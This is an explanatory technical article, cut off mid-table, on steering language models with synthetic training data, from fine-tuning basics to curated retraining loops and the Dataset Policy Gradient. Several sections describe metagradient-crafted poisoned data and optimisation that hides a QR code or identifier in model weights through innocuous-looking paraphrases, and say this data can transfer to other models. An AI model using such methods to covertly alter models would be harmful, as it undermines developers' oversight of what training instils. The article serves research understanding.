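# Steering Language Models with Synthetic Training Data

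## What steering with synthetic data means and how it differs from ordinary fine-tuning

Synthetic data is training text that a language model wrote or rewrote. Developers adopted it mainly because it costs less than text from people. They soon found that by choosing what the text contains, they could also influence how a model trained on it behaves, including which claims it treats as true and which values its answers express. Steering with synthetic data is the deliberate use of that influence. The generator is the model that produces the text, along with its prompts and filters, and the target model is the model trained on that text. The same model can serve as both.

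Suppose a developer wants a model that admits uncertainty. If a user asks for the birth date of an obscure medieval abbot and no record of it survives, the model should say it doesn't know instead of inventing a plausible year. The developer could pay people to write conversations in which an assistant does this. A cheaper method is to have a model generate many answers and keep only those that score well on some test of honesty. The developer could also generate articles instead of conversations, such as encyclopedia entries, press reports and blog posts about an AI model that admits uncertainty. All three methods produce text and then train the model on it, so telling them apart requires some idea of what training does.

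### The training stages and the next-token loss

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss:

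L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token counts towards the loss and 0 if it does not. Suppose the training text is the question about the abbot followed by "I don't know". If the model gives the word "I" a probability of 2 per cent at the start of the reply, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 50 per cent, it adds about 0.7. The formula has no term for honesty or authorship, so a sentence enters the sum in the same way whether a person or another model wrote it.

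Pretraining applies this loss to every token of a very large and varied body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline from end to end. Its models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained on 100 billion, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. For the larger of the two models, those phases took about 47 days, and everything afterward took about nine. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not converse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues through Jeb Bush, John McCain, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences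 and stops.

Midtraining has no settled definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as any phase between pretraining and the final stages that mixes specialised text with general pretraining text. Without the general text, the same procedure is called continued pretraining, an older term. Both use the next-token loss and differ only in the data mix and the schedule. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), one purpose of midtraining is to use large-scale synthetic data, and the term reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description.

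The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on pairs of prompts and responses. The loss is the same, but the switch mₜ is now 0 on the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions. Lambert adds that the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is typically one to two orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining. SFT also uses far less text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million SFT examples, then trains the model on 150,000 pairs of responses to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.

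In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers to a prompt instead of training on a given one. A reward function scores these answers, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, as in mathematics, or from a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, as in RL from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert contrasts SFT, which works token by token towards one fixed text, with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. For the abbot, an SFT example contains the words of a good reply, whereas RL only scores the replies the model writes, so it can't reward an admission of ignorance if the model never makes one.

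### An operation on weights and a source of text

Fine-tuning is a way to change a model's weights, and synthetic data is text generated by a model, so a developer can use them together or separately. For example, a developer can fine-tune on text written by people or pretrain on synthetic text.

Steering with synthetic data and ordinary fine-tuning usually overlap in practice, because most steering is done through SFT. The overlap has also grown. Lambert reports that soon after the release of ChatGPT, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results, while large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. Much ordinary fine-tuning in 2026 therefore already uses generated text, though developers may have chosen that text only to make the model do the task well.

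Generated text can also enter training much earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a generator to add short first-person reflections to ordinary pretraining documents, guided by a written constitution. The model then trains on the documents and reflections together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds generated documents after pretraining and describes its method as "mechanically equivalent" to synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which a developer trains a model on generated articles that treat a chosen claim as true. Both methods apply the next-token loss to generated documents. The choice of name depends more on when the training happens and what the developer hopes to achieve than on the computation.

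If the loss is the same and the training stage can vary, the differences must lie in the text. One difference is who writes it. By Lambert's 2026 figures, a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and that synthetic preference data has the reverse. Fifty contractors will each hedge in their own way, so many of their quirks will average out. But a single generator that hedges more about medicine than about history will do so in every batch, and the target model will be trained on a consistent pattern that the developer did not intend.

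Steering also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that the developer keeps or discards text according to its expected effect on the target model. Having a model write 50,000 answers only because contractors are expensive is not steering in this sense. For the uncertainty example, the generator might write twenty answers to each question, and a scoring program might keep those that are correct where a reference answer exists and those that admit ignorance where none does. (This procedure is called active inheritance when the score measures a trait of the text, such as length or toxicity.) A developer could filter human answers the same way, but people won't write twenty answers to every question, which leaves little to select from.

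Synthetic training text can show a behaviour or only describe it. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, call these two kinds of text demonstrations and descriptions. In a demonstration, the assistant is asked a question it can't answer and replies that it doesn't know. Training on this raises the probability of that reply in the context where the developer wants it. A description might be a magazine article reporting that a certain model admits when it doesn't know something. Training on the article raises the probability of third-person sentences about the model, rather than of the replies users should get. Whether those replies change too depends on how the model generalises from the description to its own behaviour.

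Models can generalise from descriptions of a behaviour to the behaviour itself, which was a surprising finding. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports experiments with fictional chatbots that the training data mostly described, using 300 rephrasings for each. One version included demonstrations for only two of them. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the main result was that a model trained on the statement that the chatbot Pangolin speaks German will answer in German when prompted as Pangolin. But early evidence was discouraging for cases where descriptions compete with demonstrations. Meinke and Evans trained Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant always refuses medical advice, mixed with plain statements that it should give advice about particular body parts. The statements had a systematic effect, about equivalent to raising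 the chance of answering from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, which Meinke and Evans considered too weak to matter in practice.

Descriptions are useful even if demonstrations work better, because demonstrations leave open what the model should learn from them, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining*. For example, a thousand conversations in which the assistant admits that it knows nothing about minor clergy fit the rules "admit ignorance" and "avoid questions about the Church" equally well. A document can state which rule is meant and why. Model spec midtraining trains the model on such documents before the demonstrations so that it will interpret the demonstrations as intended.

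Descriptions of a behaviour and demonstrations of it are hard to separate in a real corpus. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) noticed that their generated documents contained many worked examples of a model following the rules. When they replaced the examples for two of the rules with the same amount of plain description, the benefit on those rules shrank. In a related test, contrary demonstrations making up 2 per cent of the later fine-tuning data were enough to override the documents. Some of the success of describing a behaviour is therefore probably due to demonstrating it.

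### Two nested problems

A compact notation, which Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, use, makes the structure of the task plain. Call the dataset D. A learning procedure A, which fixes the starting model, the loss, the learning rate and so on, turns the dataset into a trained model A(D). A score Φ then measures how far that model has the property the developer wants. There is an inner problem, which is to find weights that give D a low loss, and an outer one:

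choose D to make Φ(A(D)) as large as possible.

When the developer uses a generator π instead of a fixed dataset, they adjust π to raise the average of Φ(A(D)) over the datasets D that π produces. In both cases, Φ does not appear in the inner problem if the target model trains with ordinary SFT. Training only lowers the loss on D, so the developer's aim affects the weights only through the choice of text.

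Ordinary fine-tuning in effect leaves the outer problem unsolved. The developer writes examples that look like the wanted behaviour and assumes that a model which fits them will score well. That assumption is often justified, but it is still a guess, and writing down Φ shows how much it can leave unexamined.

A made-up test for the uncertainty example has 100 questions with known answers and 100 with none. If Φ counts only admissions of ignorance on the second hundred, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets full marks. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about harmlessness, noting that an assistant that gives this answer to every question is harmless but useless. If Φ is instead the share of all 200 questions handled properly, the model that always says "I don't know" scores 0.50. A model that always guesses, and gets 80 of the answerable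 questions right, scores 0.40. A model that gets the same 80 right and admits ignorance on 90 of the unanswerable ones scores 0.85. The ranking of the first two is debatable because most users would prefer the guesser, and a developer who agrees has to change the weighting before generating any examples.

Solving the outer problem directly takes a lot of compute, because each candidate dataset needs its own training run and each run produces one number. Thrush and colleagues estimate that plain RL on a generator, with that number as the reward for the whole dataset, could take thousands of times as much compute as a typical RL problem for language models. Their alternative, the Dataset Policy Gradient, works out how much each training example contributed to the score and rewards the generator example by example.

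Most developers use the cruder method of scoring the text instead of the trained model. The filter in the abbot example does this: it rates each answer individually, without evaluating A(D). This is a reasonable shortcut, but it can fail. Suppose that every surviving "I don't know" happens to concern medieval clergy, because that is where the generator's knowledge ran out. Each answer is excellent and the dataset passes every check, but the target model learns to profess ignorance about abbots while still inventing court cases. Text quality is an even weaker guide to the trained model's behavior when the data consists of generated articles. An article can be fluent, varied and faithful to the developer's outline, but these qualities don't measure how the target model will answer a user.

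### What the developer supplies and what others can inspect

The easiest way to get a model to admit uncertainty is to prompt it, with an instruction at the top of every conversation. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect lasts only as long as the instruction is there.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Where the objective enters | What others can inspect afterwards |
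|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction, given anew with each conversation | In the wording of the instruction, while the model runs | The instruction itself, which anyone with access can read, change or delete |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Example prompts with the wanted responses | In the responses, which embody the behaviour | The examples, if the developer keeps and releases them |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a reward function | In the reward, during training | The reward function and any logged outputs; no fixed set of target responses exists |
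| Steering with synthetic data | An outline or set of principles, a generator, and often a filter or score | Before the target model trains, in what the generator writes and what the filter keeps | The outline, the generator's prompts, the filter and the full corpus, if the developer releases them |

The rows overlap. RL also trains a model on model-written text. People use separate names because in RL the model generates text during training, from weights that change at every step, while a synthetic dataset exists before the target model trains on any of it. Rejection sampling, in which the target model generates answers, the answers are filtered once, and the model is trained with SFT on those that remain, is a borderline case. Lambert treats it as part of the RLHF toolkit.

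The property in the last column is, in theory, the main attraction of generated data. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human feedback labels, and Bai and colleagues point out that even when developers publish them, no one can take in or summarise their combined effect. Anyone can read a page of principles, but an outsider learns from them only what the developer wanted. Reading the corpus also reveals less about the result than one might hope. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict what behaviour a dataset would induce, and they were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

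Tracing a behaviour back towards the training text behind it also requires access to that text. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3, so anyone can do this. Other developers release only the final weights, and for their models the last column of the table is mostly empty.

### Origins in 2022 and 2023

Early work used synthetic data to make up for a shortage of labelled data. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to train models to follow instructions, but human-written instruction data was costly to collect and narrow in range. They wrote 175 tasks by hand. In each round, they showed GPT-3 six of these tasks and two it had generated earlier, then had it write more, with inputs and answers. A filter removed new instructions that were too similar to existing ones. They fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on the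 resulting data, about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 worked instances. On a benchmark of unseen tasks, its score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained with private user data and human labels, scored 40.8. One of the researchers checked 200 generated instances and judged only 54 per cent valid in every part, so the gain probably came more from the data's format and variety than from correct answers.

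Constitutional AI, published the same month by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, aimed to change how a model behaves. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised its own answer using a written principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times with randomly drawn principles. The researchers then ran SFT on the final rewrites. In a second phase, the resulting model wrote pairs of answers, and a model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. Those choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward for RL. People still provided the labels for helpfulness, but about ten principles entirely replaced human labels for harmlessness.

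*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) combined the two approaches, using Self-Instruct's method to generate adversarial instructions on a wide range of topics in a pipeline governed by written principles. All of this work still aimed to save on labels, but Bai and colleagues had given a further motive that mattered more for steering, which was that a constitution lets developers change the objective without collecting new human feedback labels. A developer who decided halfway through that the assistant should admit uncertainty could add a sentence to the principles and generate the data again.

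## Mathematical results on fitting a dataset to a chosen objective

A developer who adds a sentence to the principles and regenerates the data has no guarantee that the new text will move the model the right way. Mathematical results cover two ways to reduce this uncertainty. The developer can keep only the outputs that score well, retrain on them and repeat. Or the developer can train the generator to write text that raises the target model's score Φ after training.

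### Retraining on selected outputs

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which a model generates samples, someone picks the ones they like, and the next model trains on the picks. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows four images for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they prefer, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. These choices steer the next model even though nobody in the loop sets out to do so.

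In their model of the choice, the current model produces K independent samples, and the reward r(x) measures how much the chooser likes sample x. The chooser picks one of the K samples, each with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}. The next model trains only on the chosen samples, by maximum likelihood, which is what the next-token loss does for text. This training doesn't use the rewards.

Take pairs, so that K is 2, and suppose that a model asked about the medieval abbot admits ignorance half the time and invents a year the other half. The chooser prefers the admission 3 to 1, which means that e^r is 3 for an admission and 1 for an invention. Let p be the share of admissions. Both answers in a pair are admissions with probability p², and then an admission is bound to win. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and the admission wins three quarters of those. The share in the next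 model's training data is therefore

p² + ¾ · 2p(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5p².

Admissions start at 50 per cent and rise to 62.5 per cent after one round, 74.2 after two and 83.8 after three. Once invented years are rare, they roughly halve in each round, and after eight rounds they make up less than 1 per cent.

Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

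((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward that the starting model's outputs reach. In the first round of the example, the variance is 1 and e^r* is 3, so the guaranteed rise is 1/6. The actual rise is 1/4, from 2 to 2.25. The variance in the formula means that selection works fastest when outputs differ a lot in reward and stops when they all score the same. Over many rounds the average goes to its maximum and the variance goes to zero.

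If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. They keep their relative frequencies, and all other outputs disappear. So selection can't produce an answer that the starting model never gives, and RL has the same limit. Selection can also remove things that the developer never thought about. If the chooser slightly prefers short admissions to long ones, the long ones eventually disappear.

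Larger groups speed this up. One round can multiply the probability of an output by at most K. As K grows without limit, the odds in the example triple every round, giving 75, 90 and 96.4 per cent after one, two and three rounds. Ferbach and colleagues show that in this limit, t rounds of retraining give the same distribution as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as loosening the penalty. These results assume that each new model reproduces the distribution of the winners perfectly, which a real network trained on a finite sample does not do. Active inheritance is roughly one round of this loop, with a program choosing the winners.

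The outcome changes when each round's training data mixes one part reference data, either real or from the starting model, with λ parts winners. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still exceeds its level in the reference data, and that the KL divergence from the reference is at most −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), provided that λ is less than 1/(K − 1). With pairs, this means winners must make up less than half of the mix.

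In the example, the real data keeps the model stable but also cancels most of the steering. When two thirds of the data is reference text in which half the answers are admissions, and one third is winners, the share of admissions reaches 54.2 per cent after the first round and settles at 56.2 per cent, instead of approaching 100. The theorem's bound of 0.69 on the KL divergence is very loose here, since the actual value at that point is about 0.008.

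Ferbach and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds, as the theory predicts. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whichever class that was. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still drifted apart because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When they mixed two parts real images with one part selected images, the class proportions stayed about equal, while the reward rose and then levelled off. I expect text filters to have the same problem with drift, since a filter for clear or confident writing could favour some subjects over others.

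Real data gives only limited protection when the curation is adversarial. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeats the CIFAR-10 retraining loop with adversarially curated samples in the data. Adding real images moved the model's output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them was not enough to protect the model.

### A reward for each training example

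In the selection process Ferbach and colleagues describe, the outputs are scored. The Dataset Policy Gradient, which Thrush and colleagues introduced in April 2026, instead starts from Φ, the trained model's score. Using Φ as a single reward for a whole dataset would take too much compute. That reward would make all the texts more likely or less likely together, including those that worked against the goal. One dataset in Thrush and colleagues' largest experiment contains 98,304 texts, and separating the useful ones from the rest would take a great many datasets, each with its own training run.

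To score the texts separately, they give every example xᵢ a multiplier wᵢ on its loss. When all the multipliers are 1, training is ordinary training. The reward for example i is the rate at which Φ would change if its multiplier went up slightly:

τᵢ = ∂Φ(A(w, D)) / ∂wᵢ, evaluated at w = 1.

This derivative is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training process. The multipliers always stay at 1, and their purpose is to let one training run produce 98,304 rewards instead of one.

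Computing a metagradient is hard because the calculation has to run backwards through every training step. Standard software stores all the intermediate results, which would take terabytes even for a toy task such as recognising handwritten digits. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that needs less storage. It saves the state of training at a few points and reruns the steps between them to recover the other states, which works only if training is fully deterministic. For T steps and a chosen number k, the storage grows as k · log_k T and the compute equals 1 + log_k T training runs. With k = 10 and 1,000 steps, that means about 30 stored states and the compute of four training runs.

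Engstrom and colleagues found that exact metagradients were often infinite, and therefore useless, for standard training routines, because the final score can change erratically with small changes in the set-up. They had to alter the routines to make the score change smoothly. They then used metagradients to select instruction data for Gemma-2B, and the selected data gave better results than the full set. They also used metagradients to create poisoned data that cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent. The best earlier attack had cut it only to 91 per cent.

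Thrush and colleagues use metagradients to train a model that writes new text. Their generator starts as Llama 3.2 Instruct, in the version with one billion weights, and its prompt only asks it to rephrase a Wikipedia article and keep the content. Each update goes as follows:

1. The generator writes four paraphrases of each article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on all the paraphrases with the ordinary next-token loss.
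3. The program measures Φ on the trained copy and computes τᵢ for every paraphrase.
4. It compares each τᵢ with those of the other paraphrases of the same article, then adjusts the generator to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison within groups comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm. After each update, the program discards the trained copy, so the next batch starts from the same target model.

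The case of a single training step shows what the reward measures. Let φ be the target model's weights, η the learning rate and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on example i. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, moves the weights to

φ′ = φ − η · Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ.

Raising wᵢ by a small amount shifts φ′ by −ηgᵢ times that amount. By the chain rule, the effect on the score is

τᵢ = −η ∇Φ · gᵢ,

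where ∇Φ is the gradient of the score at φ′. Suppose that the model has only two weights, with η = 0.1 and ∇Φ = (1, −2), so the score improves when the first weight goes up and the second goes down. An example with gradient (−3, 1) pushes the weights by (0.3, −0.1), which is right on both counts, and earns a reward of 0.5. An example with gradient (2, 0.5) pushes them by (−0.2, −0.05). It helps a little on the second weight and hurts more on the first, so its reward is −0.1. The update makes the first text more likely and the second less likely, and nobody has to know what either text is about.

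This product of two gradients is older than the Dataset Policy Gradient. It is a common approximation to an influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. The classical formula also uses the second derivatives of the loss to account for the model moving to a new optimum. Both versions describe the model near one set of parameter values, while a metagradient through 96 training steps also captures how an early example changes the effect of later ones.

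### The approximation theorem

The generator's real objective is the average of Φ over the datasets it would write. Changing the generator changes which texts appear. The metagradient instead keeps the texts fixed and changes how much each one counts. Thrush and colleagues prove that the two lead to nearly the same update. Write F for the real objective and F′ for the reweighted one, and let the target model train for T steps of SGD with batch size B and learning rate η. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the difference between the two gradients with respect to the generator's parameters:

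‖∇F − ∇F′‖ = O(η^¼ · B^−½ + √(ηT)).

The O notation omits constants that nobody has measured, so the formula can't be used to calculate the actual error. It does show that a small learning rate, large batches and a short training run help. With the settings of the largest experiment (η = 0.000005, B = 1,024 and T = 96), the first term is about 0.0015 and the second about 0.022. If the constants are similar, the length of training matters more than the batch size.

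The proof in the appendix differs slightly from the stated theorem. Its bound includes a logarithmic factor in 1/η that the theorem omits, and it uses T for training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate), whereas the theorem uses T for the number of steps. Neither difference changes the advice about learning rates and batches.

The assumptions matter more. They fall into three groups:

- The generator's log-probabilities must have bounded first and second derivatives, and the reweighted objective must be smooth too.
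- The target model must train with SGD on a loss that is smooth, convex and limited in how fast it changes. Its gradients must also be bounded somewhere, and their noise must have some minimum size in every direction.
- The score Φ must be bounded and must not change too quickly with the target model's weights.

Thrush and colleagues call these conditions fairly standard. But they include a convex loss, and neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem does not strictly cover any of the models they trained. The theorem also covers only a single update. It supports the claim that an update moves the generator in roughly the right direction from its current state, but it leaves open whether many updates lead to a good dataset, and the evidence for that is experimental.

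### Pictures, languages and an identifier

The experiments use deliberately odd objectives, to test how fine the control can get. In the largest, the target model is GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and the objective is a picture of a QR code in its weights. Thrush and colleagues took a patch of 21 by 21 numbers from the output layer and assigned each number a pixel. A pixel is black or white depending on whether training raises or lowers that number. The loss for each pixel is

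ln(1 + e^(−20·Y·Δ)),

where Y is 1 or −1 for the wanted colour and Δ is the change in the number. It is small when the number has moved the right way. Φ rises as the average of this loss falls.

For every generator step, GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on batches of 1,024 paraphrases, or 98,304 paraphrases in total. Over 200 generator steps, that is nearly 20 million. At the end, training GPT-2 on the generator's output left a scannable QR code in the patch, though QR codes tolerate some errors, so some pixels may have been wrong. The researchers had the resources for only one run and did not separately test the generator on articles it had not trained on.

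Thrush and colleagues also tried the method with a smaller picture, the number 67 in 6 by 7 pixels, and this time tested it on unseen articles. They trained the generator with metagradients through 1, 8 or 96 steps of target training, and every test used 96 steps. Only the version trained with 96 steps and the Adam optimiser got all 42 pixels right. It came close on the first run and succeeded on a second, with a different random sample of articles. They describe the final texts as coherent paraphrases. One is a short career profile of a German rally co-driver that gives no hint of a picture. This resembles subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that doesn't mention it, except that here the researchers deliberately used optimisation to hide the content.

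The texts don't always look harmless. With the same set-up, the researchers tried to shrink the overall size of the output layer's weights, measured by their ℓ² norm. The norm fell slightly, but by the 48th generator step, a paraphrase of the same rally article had become a string of unrelated words in several languages. Nothing in the reward favours readable text, and the researchers had set the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model to zero. The method can therefore produce data that looks harmless, but a developer who wants to be sure of this would have to enforce it separately.

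Two further experiments use objectives that a reader can recognise in the generated text. In the first, Llama 3.2 Instruct was both the generator and the target model, and the target trained for a single step. Φ was the target's performance on passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting text in stories, translated into German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles were in English and the prompt did not mention translation, but the generator learned to write in the language of the passages each time. For Spanish, it picked up the style of the stories before the language.

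The researchers also tried rewarding the text directly, for example with a program that estimates the probability that a text is Spanish. The generator trained with that reward briefly produced something like translation, then kept repeating "el año en el año", which the program scored highly but which was useless for training. The generator's output stayed varied with the metagradient reward, which depends on how the text affects the target model.

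To check that the data was useful beyond one step, Thrush and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 Instruct on 10 million tokens from each source and measured perplexity on held-out passages. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
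| Paraphrases from the untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator trained with SGD metagradients | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Generator trained with Adam metagradients | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| LAMBADA's own training passages (direct SFT) | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

As the last row shows, ordinary fine-tuning works better and costs far less when developers already have good examples of the kind of text they want.

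The other recognisable objective was a UUID, a 32-character identifier that software uses to label records. Φ was the target model's performance at predicting one particular UUID, which did not appear in the generator's early output. After 109 generator steps, a sample contained only zeros in UUID format. A sample from fifty steps later contained fragments of the correct UUID, and one from step 209 contained all of it, followed by an unrelated mathematics exercise. The generator got all its information about those characters from the rewards.

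### Adam and SGD

Metagradients through Adam worked in the picture, norm and UUID experiments, while those through SGD had almost no success. Poor tuning probably does not explain the difference, since Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD and did not tune the learning rate for Adam.

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's movement by a running estimate of its typical gradient size, so that all weights move by similar amounts. An example's multiplier then affects the divisor as well as the gradient, so the metagradient has terms that −η ∇Φ · gᵢ lacks, even for a single step. Thrush and colleagues conclude that the reward must account for the optimiser, which typical influence functions do not.

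They don't say why the extra terms matter so much, but the algebra suggests a reason. On the first step of a fresh run, Adam moves a weight by almost exactly

−η · G / √(G² + ε),

where G is the total gradient on that weight from the whole batch and ε is a tiny constant. Unless G is close to zero, this is just the learning rate with a plus or minus sign. One more push in a direction that the batch has already settled changes nothing, and the derivative gives no credit for it. The credit goes to examples that tip a weight for which the rest of the batch nearly cancels out. SGD's formula rewards both kinds of push. For a picture made of plus and minus signs, it is easy to see why that would be a problem. It is less obvious for the UUID, and nobody has tested this explanation.

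The table also shows that SGD partly worked. Its generator never switched languages, but its text cut the Spanish perplexity from 204.3 to 53.6. The generator may have learned the style of the stories without the language. The experiments succeed with Adam, although the theorem is about SGD. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam but have not proved it.

### Objectives that cannot be differentiated

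Φ has to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the target model's weights must produce a tiny, calculable change in the score. The loss on a UUID meets this requirement, but honesty doesn't, because measuring it requires the model to write an answer and a person or another model to judge it. The model writes by picking one token after another, and there is no derivative through those picks or through the judge's verdict.

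Ye and colleagues got around this in a follow-up that reuses the Dataset Policy Gradient to find training data with unexpected side effects. For each test question x, they wrote answers y⁺ that show the wanted behaviour and neutral answers y⁻ that don't, and used the average of

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

as the score. For the abbot, y⁺ could be "I don't know" and y⁻ an invented year. If the model gives them probabilities of 2 and 10 per cent, the score is −1.6. If training changes these to 50 and 5 per cent, it is 2.3. This is differentiable, because it uses the probabilities of fixed sentences and the model doesn't have to write anything.

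It is also only a proxy, so Ye and colleagues had a separate judge read what the trained models wrote. They pooled the method's datasets with those from three other methods, and 72 per cent of the 9,119 candidates still showed the behaviour under a stricter judge that had played no part in the search. This figure covers all four methods, which Ye and colleagues did not set out to compare fairly, so it is not a success rate for the Dataset Policy Gradient. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same datasets again.

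Computing a metagradient requires the target model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The results of Ye and colleagues make this less of a limit on the original work. They optimised their datasets on Qwen3-1.7B, and 72 per cent of those they kept also had the intended effect on all five other models they tried, including two from the Llama family. In the language experiment, too, the data lowered the Spanish perplexity of Llama 3.2 Base from 163.0 to 20.2, although that model had played no part in training the generator. So someone with access to one model may be able to influence another. This is more plausible for broad behaviours than for a QR code, which depends on specific numbers in one network.

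It is still unclear whether these results extend to much larger models. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, the version of Llama 3.2 Instruct used here has a billion, and the largest model in the transfer tests has 14 billion. Engstrom and colleagues report that REPLAY can handle models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps, but Thrush and colleagues had to cut target training to one step for the billion-weight model because of the compute required. A developer who wants an honest assistant would need many more steps on a far larger model, and would have to use a score that only approximates honesty.

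## Experiments on style, tone and other measurable traits

Length, vocabulary and rudeness are much easier to score than honesty. A program can count the words in an answer or rate its toxicity, and the score doesn't have to be differentiable if a developer only uses it to pick the best of several finished answers. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) reports an early set of experiments on such traits. The models tested, Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now several generations old, but the experiments separate two effects that newer studies still have to distinguish.

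### Passive inheritance

In passive inheritance, a target model takes on properties of the model that generated its training data, even though the prompts weren't designed to elicit them. To measure this, the researchers had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each answer the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction set. They then fine-tuned both generators and Llama 2 13B on each set of answers. Each of the six pairings used a single pass of SFT with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

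The average answer more than doubled in length when Llama 2 7B was trained on Mixtral's answers, and also when Mixtral was trained on Llama 2 7B's. Lexical diversity shifted by up to 16 per cent. Toxicity rose by at least 8 per cent in five of the six pairings, and the largest rise was 40 per cent.

The word "inheritance" is a little misleading, because the target models didn't always become more like their generators. Before training, Llama 2 7B averaged 196 tokens on the test prompts and Mixtral averaged 148, so each ended up far wordier than the model it had learned from. On a benchmark of social bias in question answering, Llama 2 13B's disability score rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after training on answers from Llama 2 7B, which scored 5.7. The rise in toxicity may have little to do with the generator, since other researchers had found that fine-tuning on ordinary helpful data can undo some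 of a model's safety training. Developers therefore can't predict a dataset's effect just by profiling the model that generated it.

### Active inheritance

Active inheritance adds a selection step. The developer collects several answers to each prompt and uses only the one that scores best on the wanted trait for SFT. Shimabucoro and colleagues tried this with ten answers per prompt from Llama 2 7B, and also with one answer from each of five models, the largest of which was Cohere's Command-R+. They used the Alpaca prompts again for length and lexical diversity. For toxicity, they used about 51,000 text openings, about 11,000 of them fairly toxic, and kept the completion that an automatic scorer rated least toxic.

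As a baseline, they trained on an answer picked at random from the same pool. Each cell below gives the score before training, after training on random picks and after training on the best picks. The diversity measure is roughly how many words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. The toxicity measure takes the score of the most toxic of 25 completions for each of 300 provocative prompts and averages those scores.

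| Generators | Target model | Length (tokens) | Lexical diversity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
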